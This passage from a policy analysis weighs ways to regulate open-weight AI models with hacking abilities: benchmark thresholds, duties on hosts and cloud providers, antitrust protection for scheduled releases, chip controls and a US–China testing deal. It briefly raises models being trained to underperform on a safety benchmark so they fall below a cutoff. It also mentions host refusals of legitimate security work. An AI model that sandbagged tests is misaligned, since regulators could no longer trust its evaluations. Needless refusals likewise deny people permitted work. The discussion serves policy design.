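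The threshold legislators choose matters even more for developers behind the frontier. The White House framework reportedly covers models with "state-of-the-art" hacking abilities, a standard that rises as the best models improve. K3.1 Pro nearly matched July's leading American models on ExploitBench, but by the time Moonshot published the weights, GPT-6 Astra was far ahead. A rule that covered only the best models might therefore exempt K3.1 Pro, even though attackers could do more with K3.1 Pro than with any open model available a few months earlier.

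A fixed cutoff would avoid this. If the law required safeguards for every model that scored above 50% on ExploitBench, it would cover K3.1 Pro but not K3. Developers might train their models to score just below the cutoff or to do badly on that test, so officials would have to keep some tasks secret and change them regularly.

### Duties on hosts and cloud providers

Officials who can't regulate a foreign developer may still be able to regulate the American companies that host its model. Most people who use K3.1 Pro, for instance, depend on a host. A law could require hosts to screen requests, close abusive accounts and refuse to run models that have failed a safety test. The law would apply equally to American and Chinese models, and a developer couldn't avoid it by declining to sign a pledge.

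These duties would limit misuse only by people who use a host. Many organisations would still want to run models privately, as Hugging Face did to protect stolen passwords. Criminals could rent bare processors or use a host in another country. The duties would have almost no effect on smaller models. Offenders kept using Stable Diffusion 1.5 on their own computers after it disappeared from Hugging Face.

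If the law placed duties only on hosts, developers might do less, as in the backfiring result of Laufer and colleagues. Making both hosts and developers responsible would reduce that risk. Hosts would also need clear rules about security work, or they would repeat the refusals that led Hugging Face to use GLM-5.2.

Cloud companies could also control who trains dangerous models. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. This kind of duty applies before there are any weights to publish, so it is much better at slowing a developer's next model than at limiting the harm from one already released.

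### Antitrust protection in exchange for scheduled releases

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, has proposed protecting AI companies from antitrust law if they release open models on a schedule. This would address an obstacle to cooperation, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow down. Protected companies could agree on a waiting period that lets defenders use a model before everyone else.

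A schedule would suit the policy that did best in Commey's main example, which gave chosen defenders early access before public release. American open models might also win customers from Chinese ones, leaving careless foreign developers with less business. But a fixed release date works badly when a company discovers a danger late. If tests in the final week showed that a model could help someone make a virus, the developer would need a way to cancel the release without losing its protection.

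Rivals outside the arrangement could still publish first. Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind in cyber skills, so delaying a release much longer than that might give defenders little extra time. Companies could also misuse the protection to agree on prices or shut out competitors, as critics of regulatory capture fear. Congress could reduce that danger by protecting only agreements about testing and release dates, and requiring companies to publish them.

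### Chip controls and an agreement with China

Chip controls can affect a Chinese developer without its consent. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that American officials accuse Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. If the accusation is true, better enforcement might have delayed K3. Members of both parties want to add tighter rules to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or letting Chinese companies use them remotely. These were still proposals at the start of December.

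Export controls on chips would leave existing models in circulation, and they wouldn't make a Chinese developer more careful with the chips it had. They might make it more dependent on distillation. The controls would mainly give American companies more time, and those companies would have to decide whether to use it to improve safety or to extend their lead.

Amodei accepts that safety testing would work only if it were global and China's government took part. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible on biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten China too. China has drafted export controls on AI that generates malware, which suggests its officials also see some dangers in unrestricted release.

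Amodei's other proposals make that agreement harder to reach. Chinese officials may be reluctant to let foreigners help test their companies' models while the United States tries to keep those companies behind. American negotiators could offer to relax some chip controls in return for this testing, but Amodei regards the controls as the most direct protection against his greatest fear. A narrower agreement might avoid this conflict. Each government could test whether its own companies' models could help with biological weapons before release, using methods that both had approved. Both could leave their military systems out of the talks.

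Either side could check part of such an agreement by downloading the other's open-weight models and repeating the tests. Cheating would be easier to detect than with a secret model, but the weights would already be public by the time anyone detected it. To prevent a dangerous release, inspectors would need access beforehand, which the White House also asks closed American developers to give under its programme.
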